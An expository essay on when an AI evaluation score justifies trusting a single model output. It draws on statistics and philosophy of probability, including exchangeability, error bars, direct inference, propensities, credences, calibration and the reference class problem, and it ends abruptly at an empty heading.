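# When an evaluation score justifies trusting a single AI output

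## An average score and a single output

An evaluation score summarises how an AI system did on a set of test cases, usually as the share it got right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to compare products. But users must decide whether to act on a single output, as a doctor does when reading a suggested diagnosis for one patient. Statisticians and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about how the rate in a group applies to a single member, and many people now face the same problem when they use AI at work.

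Suppose a model answers 1,000 test cases and gets 950 right, a score of 95%. It gets 891 of the 900 routine cases right (99%), but only 59 of the 100 unusual ones (59%). If a user then asks the model one question, what can they conclude about the answer from the 95% score?

### From the test cases to one more case

The 1,000 cases make up the test set. The evaluators already know the answers to those, so they are mainly interested in the population, which is the set or distribution of cases that the test set is meant to represent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) proposes treating test questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" whose mean the score estimates. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish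 benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. A user with a new question needs generalized accuracy, which is harder to estimate. Rerunning the model on the same 1,000 cases can measure its accuracy on those cases to any desired precision. But as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, rerunning doesn't reduce the uncertainty about untried cases, and it cannot correct an unrepresentative mix.

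Generalizing from the test set to the population requires an assumption about how the test cases were chosen. The usual assumption is independent sampling, which means that each case is drawn from the population without affecting any other draw. Real tests often violate this assumption. For example, reading-comprehension tests include several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests include the same question in many languages.

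A weaker assumption, exchangeability, is more relevant to the user. Cases are exchangeable when their order carries no information, so that shuffling them leaves every joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but so are balls drawn from an urn without replacement, which are not independent. Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, based their account of statistics on this idea because they held that inference ends in a statement about a further individual. They complained that standard procedures concentrate on the data and tend to ignore the case at hand. On their definition, a new unit is exchangeable with n old ones if all n + 1 are exchangeable together. When that holds and n is large, the probability of an event in the new unit is its frequency among the old ones. So if the user's question could just as well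 have been any of the test questions, the probability that the model gets it right is about 95%.

The conclusion depends mostly on whether the new question is exchangeable with the thousand in the test. Lindley and Novick treat probability as a number that a person assigns to an event given what they know, so exchangeability is a judgement that can be revised. A doctor who knows nothing else about forty treated patients may judge them exchangeable with respect to recovery, but no longer do so after learning their sex. Likewise, a user who can see that a question is unusual should not treat it as a random one of the thousand. Whether the right rate is then 95%, 99% or 59% is a separate problem.

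### What the 95% is an average of

A language model usually samples its answers, so it can get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. Write r(x) for the chance that its answer to input x is correct. Accuracy on the population is the average of r(x), with each input weighted by how often it comes up:

accuracy = E[r(x)]

In Milletarì and Kundu's two-task example, an agent gets one task 75% of the time and succeeds on it with probability 0.2. It gets the other 25% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.8. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, which is not its chance of success on either task.

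The 95% model may be like that too. Suppose r(x) is 0.99 on every routine case and 0.59 on every unusual one. If nine tenths of the population is routine cases, the average is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95. A model with r(x) = 0.95 on every case has the same accuracy, and so does a model that always succeeds on 95% of cases and always fails on the rest.

| Pattern of r(x) | Average | Variance between cases | Mean variance within a case |
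|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on every case | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| 0.99 on nine tenths of cases, 0.59 on one tenth | 0.95 | 0.0144 | 0.0331 |
| 1 on 95% of cases, 0 on 5% | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0 |

The two variances add up to 0.0475 in every row. If the evaluators sample cases independently, run each case once and record no labels such as "routine", the three models produce exactly the same distribution of test results, so more test cases of the same kind would not help tell them apart. But the models are very different for a user. If the last model gets a case wrong, it will get it wrong every time the user asks again.

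The same average score can come with different patterns of error. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, describes a group of language models that averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions, one of word problems about small tables of data and the other of arguments to mark as valid or invalid. The models were more consistent on each individual table question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. In *NIBench* (2026), a neuroimaging benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-astra both scored 73.1% at judging whether evidence supported a scientific claim, contradicted it or left it undetermined. Claude Opus 5.5 drew a firm conclusion too readily 18 times and was too cautious 11 times, while the counts for GPT-6-astra were 7 and 22. Each made 29 mistakes, but someone relying on a single "undetermined" verdict would want to know which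 model gave it.

### What the error bar covers

A careful evaluator reports the score with an interval. For right-or-wrong scoring of n independent cases with observed score s, the standard 95% interval that Miller recommends is

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

With s = 0.95 and n = 1,000, the square root is about 0.0069, and the interval runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%. The interval's 95% confidence level is unrelated to the model's 95% score. It means that if evaluators repeatedly drew a fresh 1,000 cases and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the population accuracy.

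In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that the formula misstates the uncertainty on small test sets, and they recommend other intervals, including Edwin Wilson's. At 1,000 cases the choice hardly matters, since Wilson's method gives 93.5% to 96.2%. Dependence between cases can cause larger errors. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one that ignores dependence. In the extreme case, if the 1,000 cases were 100 documents with ten questions each, and the model always got all ten right or all ten wrong, the test would contain only 100 independent results and the interval would widen to about 90.7% to 99.3%.

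Even a perfect interval, however, gives a range for the average of r(x), not for the chance that a particular answer is right. In the example, the rate for routine cases lies above the interval of 93.6% to 96.4%, and the rate for unusual cases lies far below it. A test a hundred times larger with the same score would narrow the interval to about 94.9% to 95.1%, but the model would be no more likely to answer an unusual question correctly.

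### Where chance comes in

Chance can affect which case a model receives, such as whether a clinic's next patient has a common or a rare complaint. It can also affect which answer the model samples for that case and, if the model is making a forecast, the outcome itself. Milletarì and Kundu separate variation between cases from variation between sampled answers in their mathematics, because extra runs on a task reduce only the noise from sampling answers.

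Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, describe a judge deciding bail with a model's prediction of whether the defendant will reoffend. They see two main reasons to distrust that prediction. The data may contain too few people like this defendant, or some of the people most like this defendant may have reoffended while others did not. More data can fix the shortage, but if similar people really do behave differently, no amount of data about them will settle in advance whether this defendant will reoffend. We can picture the remaining uncertainty as the share of possible futures in which the defendant reoffends. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, calls this picture "closer to science fiction than to real science", though he allows that it helps people understand a number.

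Many questions that people put to AI systems have answers that are already fixed. A sum has a value, and a contract either contains a termination clause or does not. By the time the user reads the reply to such a question, it is already right or wrong. If r(x) is 0.59 for this question, about 59 of every 100 runs would give a correct answer, but the user has the output of only one run and does not know whether it is correct. The 0.59 describes the runs, and it can apply to this answer only as a measure of the user's uncertainty. Philosophers disagree about whether probability can mean anything more than that for a single event.

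### The step from a rate to a case

The reasoning that takes a user from the score to the answer has a standard form, which logicians call direct inference:

1. A share p of the Fs are G.
2. This is an F.
3. So this is G with probability p.

Here the Fs are the model's answers to cases from the population, G is "correct", and p is 0.95. The premises do not guarantee the conclusion, and later information can overturn it. According to Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, someone who justifiably believes both premises has a defeasible reason for the conclusion. On the classic account, that reason lapses if the person also knows of a narrower class that contains the case and has a different rate. For example, if 5% of dogs have fleas, then 5% is a fair estimate of the chance that a neighbour's dog has them, until one learns that the dog is a dachshund and that dachshunds have a different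 rate. But a class can be too narrow to be useful. In a class that contains only this dog, the rate is either 0 or 1, and someone who has not examined the dog cannot tell which. The same is true of a class that contains only a single answer to a settled question.

Direct inference looks safest in games of chance. *Frequentist Inference without Repeated Sampling* (2019) discusses an example in which a condemned man will go free if he correctly names the colour of the ball he is about to draw from an urn of 999 white balls and one black. He chooses white and assigns a 99.9% probability to being right on that one draw. This seems reasonable because he knows what is in the urn, draws at random, and has no other information about the ball. None of these conditions holds for the user of a model. The 95% is an estimate from a sample. The user's question was not chosen at random, and people may well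 turn to a model precisely when their question is unusual. The user can also read the question, and may notice something that makes the model more or less likely to answer it correctly.

Because the 95% is an estimate, the user needs two inferences. Kyburg, in *The Basic Bayesian Blunder*, separates inverse inference, which goes from a sample to the population, from direct inference, which goes from the population to a new sample or case. The interval of 93.6% to 96.4% belongs to the inverse step. Statisticians have argued mostly over that step and, as Kyburg remarks, long assumed the direct one was unproblematic. He stresses that added premises can undermine either. For example, it is reasonable to expect that the next ten tosses of a fair coin will not all be heads, but it is no longer reasonable after learning that nine of them have already come up heads. Lindley and Novick avoid inferring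 through the population by judging the new case exchangeable with the old ones, but that judgement also fails when similar information is added.

### Trusting a system, a policy or an output

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed from trusting a prediction enough to act on it. Trusting a policy of relying on the system's answers for a certain kind of work falls between the two.

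An average score is best suited to judging a policy of accepting every answer. If a correct answer saves the user ten minutes and a wrong one wastes two hours, the policy gains 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 120 = 3.5 minutes per question on average over many questions from the population. A firm that asks a thousand questions a week can plan on that gain, which already accounts for about fifty errors a week. The same policy loses about 43 minutes per question on the unusual cases, so people with those cases are worse off on average even though the firm gains overall. Kyburg notes that statisticians with qualms about single cases turned to policies long ago and spoke of rules and "inductive behavior" instead of probabilities. This may not avoid the problem, since Appleby objects in *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* that somebody who counts on a long run of trials is making a bet about one particular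 long run.

Trusting a system requires more than a good average score. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) defines reliability as dependable performance of an intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions, and holds that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability. An example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows why trust in a system, in a policy of accepting its outputs, and in a single output each need separate justification. They trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it was right on 94% of the posts they had held back for testing. But when they examined a single prediction, they found that it was driven by words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This shortcut would probably keep working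 on further posts from the same archive, so a policy of accepting the labels there might still be right 94% of the time. The score doesn't justify expecting the same accuracy on posts from elsewhere, and the individual prediction had no good basis even if it was correct.

A low average can mislead as well. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) imagine a yes-or-no classifier that is 50% accurate, no better than a coin flip, but is more likely to be correct on some types of input than on others. A user who learns this pattern can justifiably trust the classifier on particular cases despite its low score. They conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on knowing the patterns that distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and that any claim of trust should state what the user is trusting the model to do. To trust a single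 answer on this basis in the 950-in-1,000 example, a user would have to be able to tell whether the question is routine or unusual.

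## What a probability of one case can mean

Direct inference ends in a sentence such as "this output is correct with probability 0.95". Since the output is either correct or incorrect, it isn't obvious what would make that sentence true. The 0.95 could be the rate in some group of outputs, the strength of a physical tendency, or someone's degree of belief. Philosophers have defended each reading, but they also have to explain why the number should affect what the user does. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* raises the same problem in medicine: what could a doctor mean by thinking that a patient has a 10% chance of a stroke in the next five years, or that a statin would reduce it?

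### Frequencies

The simplest way to read a probability is as a share of counted cases, which *On Individual Risk* calls enumerative probability. If 950 of 1,000 test answers are correct, the probability of a correct answer is 95%. That claim is true and easy to check, but it only describes the thousand answers as a group. Dawid gives the example of a 2013 newspaper article in which the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and that the risk is different for each woman. She took the figure as a fact about herself, but it was a rate among carriers. It apparently came from a genetic testing company's website, which gave risks of up to 87% for people with a mutation in either of two genes.

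Treating one case as a very short run doesn't explain what a probability of that case means. Hart and colleagues tried this in 2007, during a dispute over scores that predict violence. In their example, a card player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, so he should win 75% of the time. Their 95% interval for his success rate was 74% to 76% over 10,000 deals, 66% to 82% over 100, and 12% to 99% for a single deal. Dawid objects that the success rate on a single deal can only be 0% or 100%, neither of which is in the interval.

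A count also makes probability depend on how many cases there happen to be. If someone tosses a fair coin three times and then melts it down, the share of heads cannot have been one half. Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises therefore identified probability with a limit. If f_N is the share of heads in the first N tosses, the probability of heads is the value that f_N approaches as N grows without end:

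p = lim f_N as N → ∞

Nobody observes this limit, so it is an idealisation even for coins. Von Mises also required that the limit stay the same under any rule for selecting tosses in advance. He called a sequence with these properties a collective, and held that probabilities exist only within collectives. An insurer can speak of the death rate among insured men of forty, but for von Mises the "probability of death" of a single man has no meaning, however much the insurer knows about his health. By the same reasoning, a developer could state a probability for a long sequence of outputs, but nobody could state one for the single output on a user's screen. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026), another frequency account, takes a similar view of atoms. On this account, physicists can assign a decay probability only if they can measure a collection of such atoms, and saying that a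 single atom has one is only a metaphor.

Reichenbach was less willing to give up assigning probabilities to single cases. He thought that a probability statement about one case gets its meaning from a class that contains the case. Someone who acts on such a statement makes what he called a posit, treating the more frequent outcome as true without knowing that it is. People who always posit the more frequent outcome will be right more often in the long run, which is a good reason to adopt the habit, but the user wants a reason to rely on one particular answer.

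Appleby argues in *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* that a long run is itself a single case, and this objection applies here too. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the chance that the share of heads falls outside 48% to 52% is less than one in ten thousand. To explain that chance as a frequency, we would have to imagine many such runs, and the same question would arise about all of them together.

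### Tendencies

Karl Popper worked extensively on the frequency theory of probability before abandoning it, largely because of single events. He considered a long series of throws with a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, with two or three throws of a fair die mixed in. The share of sixes in the series is still about a quarter, yet the probability of a six on one of the fair throws is surely a sixth. Popper concluded that the probability depends on the conditions that produce the throw, whichever series the throw belongs to. He called this probability a propensity, meaning a physical tendency of those conditions to yield the outcome.

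Later philosophers disagreed about what has the tendency. Donald Gillies attributed it to repeatable conditions, which tend to produce frequencies close to p over a long series of repetitions. He treated the probability of a single event as a degree of belief. Ronald Giere placed the tendency in the individual trial and compared it with electric charge, which physicists also define by what it does. David Miller held that a propensity depends on the complete state of the universe at the time.

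A language model that samples its answers is a good test of these views. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a random number generator picks one. If r(x), the chance of a correct answer to a question, is 0.59, Gillies could say that the model and the prompt, run with fresh random numbers, have a tendency of 0.59 to produce a correct answer, and that we can estimate this tendency by rerunning the prompt. This seems right, but the tendency is a property of the set-up, not of the particular answer on the screen.

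Giere's account is closer to what the user wants, because it would attach the 0.59 to the run that produced the answer. However, computers usually generate "random" numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting value called a seed. Once the seed is set, the run can have only one outcome. The seed is part of the state of the universe, so on David Miller's account the tendency was 0 or 1 all along.

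A deterministic model always returns the same answer to the same input, so on a question with a settled answer, its tendency to be correct is 0 or 1, even on Gillies's account. If the model scores 95%, "correct with probability 0.95" is false of every answer it gives. A defender of propensities could widen the set-up to include drawing the question at random from the population, which would give a tendency of 0.95, but the user did not draw the question at random. Choosing how widely to describe the set-up also amounts to choosing a group of cases, and Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this choice arises in every informative account of probability.

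David Miller avoids the choice, since there is only one complete state of the universe. Hájek complains that accounts like this are "no-theory" theories, which leave it obscure why probability should guide anyone's reasoning or decisions. The complaint seems fair, because nobody can recreate the state of the universe repeatedly and estimate the tendency from the frequency of outcomes. A single outcome doesn't reveal it either, because any value strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with both success and failure. Giere's comparison with charge doesn't help much, since physicists can measure charge through its effects. *On Individual Risk* also finds little guidance on how to assess a propensity except by going back to frequencies.

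### Humphreys's paradox

Tendencies also have a direction in time, and conditional probabilities do not. Paul Humphreys built an argument on this difference in 1985, using a photon that may or may not hit a half-silvered mirror. Suppose the photon has a tendency of 0.5 to hit the mirror and, if it hits, a tendency of 0.5 to pass through. If it misses the mirror, it cannot pass through. Write I for hitting the mirror and T for passing through. The ordinary rules give:

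P(T) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

P(I | T) = P(I and T) / P(T) = 0.25 / 0.25 = 1

As an inference, this is correct, because a photon that passed through the mirror must have hit it. But Humphreys argued that what the photon does later cannot affect its earlier tendency to hit the mirror. That tendency should stay at 0.5 whether or not the photon passes through. The same quantity would then have to be both 1 and 0.5, so conditional propensities do not obey the ordinary rules of probability. Humphreys later explained in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances* that the photon was meant to represent any system whose conditional propensities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

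Evaluators compute reversed probabilities all the time. In the running example, the model makes 50 mistakes, 41 of them on unusual questions, so the probability that a question was unusual given that the answer was wrong is 41/50, or 82%. This figure is a frequency, and also a sensible degree of belief for someone who learns only that an answer was wrong. It can't be a tendency, because a wrong answer can't make the question that came before it unusual.

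One reply attaches the probabilities to the whole set-up. *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox* proposes that each set-up has its own probability function, which obeys the standard rules, and that a conditional probability can be a ratio of two of its values. For a fair die, the probability of a 2 given an even number is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3, which doesn't imply that rolling an even number causes the 2. This removes the contradiction, but the conditional probability no longer measures how strongly one event tends to bring about another.

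Hájek (2023) notes in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that Gillies also thinks we can keep the standard axioms despite the paradox. *A critique of empiricist propensity theories* replies that Gillies's theory still faces a variant of the paradox because he identifies propensities with probabilities. *Propensities and pragmatism* drops that identification and returns to an older conception of probabilistic dispositions, which it finds in Charles Sanders Peirce. According to Lyon, in *From Kolmogorov, to Popper, to Renyi*, propensity theorists can solve the original paradox by adopting different axioms and denying that backward propensities exist, but a more general version survives. None of these replies would give an answer that is already right or wrong a 0.95 tendency to be right.

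### Degrees of belief

A person can have a credence about anything they are unsure of, including the past. Credences are standardly measured through betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that a person's credence in an event is the price, in units, at which they would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. So a user with a credence of 0.95 that an answer is correct would regard 95 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if it is. The user can have this credence even if the model is deterministic or the question already has a settled answer.

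The betting picture also explains why credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose the user has a credence of 0.95 that the answer is correct and 0.10 that it is incorrect. Someone could sell them two bets for $1.05, one that pays a dollar if the answer is correct and one that pays a dollar if it is incorrect. Exactly one bet will pay, so the user loses five cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Real people may refuse to bet, or may have no single price they regard as fair, so it is best to treat the bet as a way of describing a credence.

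But avoiding sure losses is a weak requirement. A user who has seen the model get 950 of 1,000 questions right can still meet it while being 20% confident that the answer is correct and 80% confident that it isn't. One response is to ask how probable a correct answer is on the evidence, regardless of what anyone believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Williamson points out that a proposed law of nature can be improbable on present evidence even though its objective chance of being true is 1. Similarly, a deterministic model's answer can have a tendency of 1 to be correct while the user's evidence makes that only 95% probable. James Joyce and others doubt that evidence determines such probabilities, so we still need an account of how the test results should affect the user's credence.

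David Lewis proposed one link in 1980, which he called the Principal Principle. Suppose a reasonable person who has not yet learned anything about the matter has a credence function C. Then, for an event A and any admissible further evidence E:

C(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x

If all you know about a coin is that its chance of landing heads is 0.32, you should be 32% confident of heads. Further evidence should not change that confidence if it is admissible, which roughly means that it bears on the outcome only by bearing on the chance. Past tosses of the coin are normally admissible, but a film of the next toss is not. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid describes chance as a "universal expert", because anyone who learned its value should adopt it. He adds that this principle doesn't help anyone find that value.

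For Lewis, chances change over time. Before a sampling model runs, the chance of a correct answer may be 0.59, ignoring the complication about seeds. Once the answer exists, the chance is 0 or 1. A user who knows the earlier figure can still use it if they know nothing else about how the run turned out, but they have usually read the answer. Someone who knows nothing about the subject may not be able to tell from reading it whether it is correct, in which case 0.59 is still reasonable. If the answer contradicts itself, though, the user has evidence that the earlier chance did not reflect. For a deterministic model, the principle is little help even before the run, because the user would have to know whether the answer is correct to know its chance.

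Bruno de Finetti found a route from frequency to credence that doesn't mention chance at all. He proved that if a person judges a potentially endless sequence of cases to be exchangeable, their probability for any particular sequence of n results with k successes must have the form

P = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ)

Here θ is a possible long-run success rate, and F describes how the person spreads their belief over the possible rates. The person must therefore be certain that a limiting frequency exists, and if they learned its value, they should adopt it as their credence for each case. None of this requires them to assume that a physical probability exists.

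Observed results can guide belief even before anyone knows the limit. If a person initially regards every value of θ as equally plausible, then after k successes in n cases their credence that the next case will succeed is (k + 1)/(n + 2). With 950 successes in 1,000 cases, this is 951/1,002, or 94.9%. Suppose a sceptic starts with a credence of 20%, held as firmly as if they had already seen two successes in ten cases, and an optimist starts at 80% with the same firmness. After the test, their credences are 952/1,010 and 958/1,010, or about 94.3% and 94.9%, so the thousand cases nearly remove their disagreement. But someone who was certain from the beginning that θ was 0.5 would not change their credence after any number of results, although their beliefs are exchangeable too.

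A case can belong to several exchangeable sequences, so de Finetti's result does not give it a single correct credence. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, about to take a statistics exam. We could look at how often Karl fails his other exams, how often other students fail statistics, or how often Karl would fail statistics over repeated attempts. For an AI system, the parallel figures are the model's success rate on other questions, other models' success rate on this question, and this model's success rate over repeated runs of the prompt. Any of these could be the right credence for a person who knew only that figure and judged the relevant cases exchangeable. A person with full records of many students on many exams has to combine them, and Dawid calls it "far from obvious" how to do that.

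Repeated attempts do not always reveal the true risk of a single attempt, as a counterexample from Dawid shows. Suppose Karl's confidence rises with each pass and falls with each failure. We can model this with an urn that starts with one red ball for success and one green ball for failure. After each draw, we return the ball and add another of the same colour. The chance of red is 1/2 on the first draw and rises to 2/3 after one red. The sequence is exchangeable, and the share of reds settles at a limit that could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Even if that limit is 0.9, the chance of red on the first draw was still 1/2. Similarly, if a user keeps asking a model the same question in one conversation, and each answer makes the model more likely to repeat itself, the reruns could partly determine the long-run success rate.

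### Peirce's card puzzle

These accounts are hardest to defend when someone has only one chance. In 1878 Peirce, who then understood probability as a frequency, imagined a man who must draw a card, once only, from one of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and one black card, and the other has 25 black cards and one red card. A red card brings him eternal happiness, and a black card everlasting misery.

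The man should obviously choose the mostly red pack. But Peirce thought that probability concerns a kind of inference that people repeat indefinitely, so it has no meaning for one draw by itself. If the man draws the black card from that pack, he can say that he acted reasonably, but Peirce replies that this would only show that his reason was worthless. If he draws a red card, Peirce considers that only a happy accident.

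Peirce then argued that everybody is in the man's position, because a person takes only a finite number of risks in a lifetime. Any difficulty in applying probability to a single draw therefore also arises for a lifetime of draws. A gambler who doubles the stake after every loss will usually win at first, but if he plays long enough, he will have a run of losses he cannot afford. Peirce thought that even an insurance company must eventually fail in this way.

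Peirce answered that a logical person must not care only about their own fate. If the man cares equally about everyone who could ever face such a choice, he has a reason to want them all to choose the mostly red pack, since about 96% of them will then be saved. The group he cares about has to be unlimited, because any finite group could be unlucky. Peirce compared him to a soldier who runs to scale a wall, knowing that he will probably be shot but that the fort will fall if the whole regiment charges with him. Peirce thought that people who lack this heroism can still be logical if they recognise that such an attitude is possible and reason as someone who had it would.

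This is a strange reason for choosing a pack, because a thoroughly selfish man should make the same choice, and so should the last person alive. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who discussed the puzzle in the 1980s, could not believe that he would be thinking of other people's draws at such a moment, and came to think that we cannot explain any further why we ought to choose the better pack. *MS 472 (1903)*, the manuscript of one of Peirce's later lectures, still holds that the theory of chances offers no sound way to investigate inferences about individual instances.

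A propensity theorist can say that the mostly red pack has a stronger tendency to yield a red card on this draw. That claim concerns the right event, but it doesn't explain why the man should care about a tendency that may not produce a red card. A credence theorist has a better answer. The man knows nothing that favours any one card in that pack over another, so his credence in drawing each card should be 1/26, and his credence in drawing a red one should be 25/26. He prefers happiness to misery, so he should choose the pack that makes him more confident of happiness. This argument applies even if he draws only once, because the proportion of red cards is the proportion of possible draws that would make him happy.

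The argument relies on the better outcome being more probable with one pack than with the other, not on a precise value for happiness. It therefore holds even if happiness and misery have infinite positive and negative value, which would make the expected value of both packs undefined. The man may still draw the black card, but it's unclear why this should show that his reason was worthless. He chose well given what he knew, and no method of choosing could have guaranteed a red card. The argument also assumes that he has equal credence in every card, and a user's question may not be exchangeable with the test questions in that way.

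### Many decisions and one

Frequencies are more directly useful to someone who makes many decisions. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, shows exactly when adding up expected gains predicts a person's actual gains. He treats a probability as the output of a prediction method, not a property of the event, so it depends on what information the method uses and how. On this view, Jolie could treat 87% as her own risk, as long as she understood that a different method might have given a different number.

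His result concerns a finite list of predictions p₁, …, p_d. For each one, yᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the person receives uᵢ(1) or uᵢ(0) accordingly. Predictions are calibrated on a set of events when their sum equals the number of those events that happen. Now group the events by what they are worth if they happen, and again by what they are worth if they don't. If the predictions are calibrated on every one of these groups, then

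Σ [yᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − yᵢ)uᵢ(0)] = Σ [pᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − pᵢ)uᵢ(0)]

The left side is the total the person actually receives, and the right side is the total they expected. The proof is short. When several events are worth the same amount, the total depends only on how many of them happen, and calibration gives the right number. So if the predictions for two policies both meet the condition, the policy with the higher expected total also produces the higher actual total.

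We can apply this to the user who saves ten minutes with a correct answer and loses two hours with a wrong one. Suppose they face 1,000 questions on which the model performs exactly as it did in the test, and they gain nothing from an answer they decline to use. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, accepting it is worthwhile in expectation when 10p − 120(1 − p) is above 0, or p is above about 0.923. The predictions are 0.99 for routine questions and 0.59 for unusual ones, so the user should accept only the 900 routine answers. Their expected gain is 900 × (0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 120) = 7,830 minutes. Of those answers, 891 are correct and 9 are wrong, so their actual gain is also 891 × 10 − 9 × 120 = 7,830 minutes.

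A prediction of 0.95 for every question is calibrated on the thousand questions as a whole, and it gives the correct gain from accepting every answer, 3,500 minutes. But it gives a gain of only 3,150 minutes from accepting just the routine answers, less than half the true figure, because it is not calibrated on the routine questions by themselves. The predictions have to be calibrated on the groups a policy creates. As Höltgen notes, comparing every possible combination of decisions would require perfect predictions.

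The theorem involves no randomness and no long run, so for many decisions it does what Peirce wanted without an infinite community. It does assume that the predictions will be calibrated on the particular events the person is about to face, and only past experience can support that assumption. Höltgen offers a counting argument for trusting such experience. Of all possible samples of d predictions from a larger collection, the share with an average calibration error at least ε above that of the whole collection is at most exp(−dε²/2). With ε = 0.15, this limit is about 10% for samples of 200 and 0.4% for samples of 500. For a single prediction it is about 99%, so the argument gives almost no assurance about one case.

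In Peirce's example, the man's happiness or misery depends on a single draw. Predictions are calibrated on a single event only if they give it a probability of 0 or 1 and turn out to be right, so a prediction of 25/26 cannot be calibrated whichever card he draws. A milder version of this problem arises in ordinary life if one of the user's thousand questions concerns a decision worth a hundred times more than all the others together. Good calibration on the other 999 then hardly helps to predict the total.

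Höltgen accepts this limit and thinks it is too much to hope for calibration over a few grave decisions, such as a choice of treatment for breast cancer. He suggests judging the policy behind a decision instead of the single decision. He also argues that good calibration in the past still gives some reason, perhaps a small one, to expect the more probable outcome in a single case. This step is direct inference again, and it depends on the case being a fair sample of the earlier ones.

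He also suggests that people can reasonably be more averse to risk when the stakes are high and they have few comparable decisions, and he represents this by replacing a single probability with a range. Suppose the user thinks the chance of a correct answer to an important question is between 0.60 and 0.95. With the same relative stakes as before, accepting the answer gains 3.5 minutes in expectation at the top of the range and loses 42 minutes at the bottom, so a cautious user would check it first. Höltgen proves a version of his theorem for ranges, but it does not cover a single decision either unless the range extends to 0 or 1, so the user's caution has to come from their own attitude to risk.

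## Which group of cases an output should be judged by

A past success rate is a guide to a new case only if the new case resembles the old ones, and any case resembles many different groups of cases. In the nineteenth century, the English logician John Venn asked how likely it was that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to indefinitely many classes, including fifty-year-olds, Englishmen and people with tuberculosis, and these classes have different survival rates. Reichenbach later called this the problem of the reference class, the group whose rate we apply to the new case.

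The outputs of AI models raise the same problem. A question might be about law, written in Portuguese and based on a long document, and the model may have a different success rate on each of these kinds of question. In the example of 1,000 test cases, an unusual question belongs both to the full set, on which the model is right 95% of the time, and to the 100 unusual cases, on which it is right 59% of the time.

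### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

In 1949 Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which we can compile reliable statistics. Adding a condition narrows a class, so "Englishmen aged fifty" is narrower than "Englishmen".

Narrower classes give more accurate predictions, as long as we know the rate of correct answers in each. Suppose we score each prediction by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Predicting 0.95 for all thousand questions gives an average penalty of 0.0475. Predicting 0.99 for the routine questions and 0.59 for the unusual ones lowers it to 0.0331. Splitting a class can never raise the average penalty if we know the true rate in each part.

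We have to estimate the rates, and the estimates are less precise for narrow classes because they contain fewer cases. The interval is 93.6% to 96.4% for the whole test and about 49% to 69% for the unusual questions. The second interval is seven times as wide, but someone with an unusual question should still use it, because all of it lies far below 95%.

We can work out roughly when a narrower class is worth using. Let r be its true success rate, m the number of test cases in it, and d the difference between r and the rate in the larger class. The estimate from the narrow class has an expected squared error of r(1 − r)/m. If we know the larger class's rate precisely and use that instead, the squared error is d². The narrow class therefore gives the better estimate when

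m > r(1 − r)/d²

For the unusual questions, r is 0.59 and d is 0.36, so two test cases would be enough. If a subgroup of the unusual questions has a true rate of 54%, only five points below the rate for the whole group, the subgroup is the better class only if it has about 100 test cases, which is as many as the whole group contains.

Hájek complains that "reliable" is vague and may depend on the context. The formula makes the term precise for one purpose, accurate prediction, but it requires d, which we can estimate only with data from the same small group whose reliability is in doubt.

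Without the reliability condition, Reichenbach's rule would always lead to a class containing only the case itself. An American court came close to using such a class after customs officers caught Charles Shonubi at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. His sentence depended on how much he had carried on all eight of his smuggling trips, so the court multiplied 427.7 by eight. An appeals court rejected this for lack of "specific evidence". Prosecutors then used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. Critics asked why this was the right class, since Shonubi also belonged to the class of all smugglers at that airport and, because of his day job, to the class of toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge.

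### Classes that cannot be ranked

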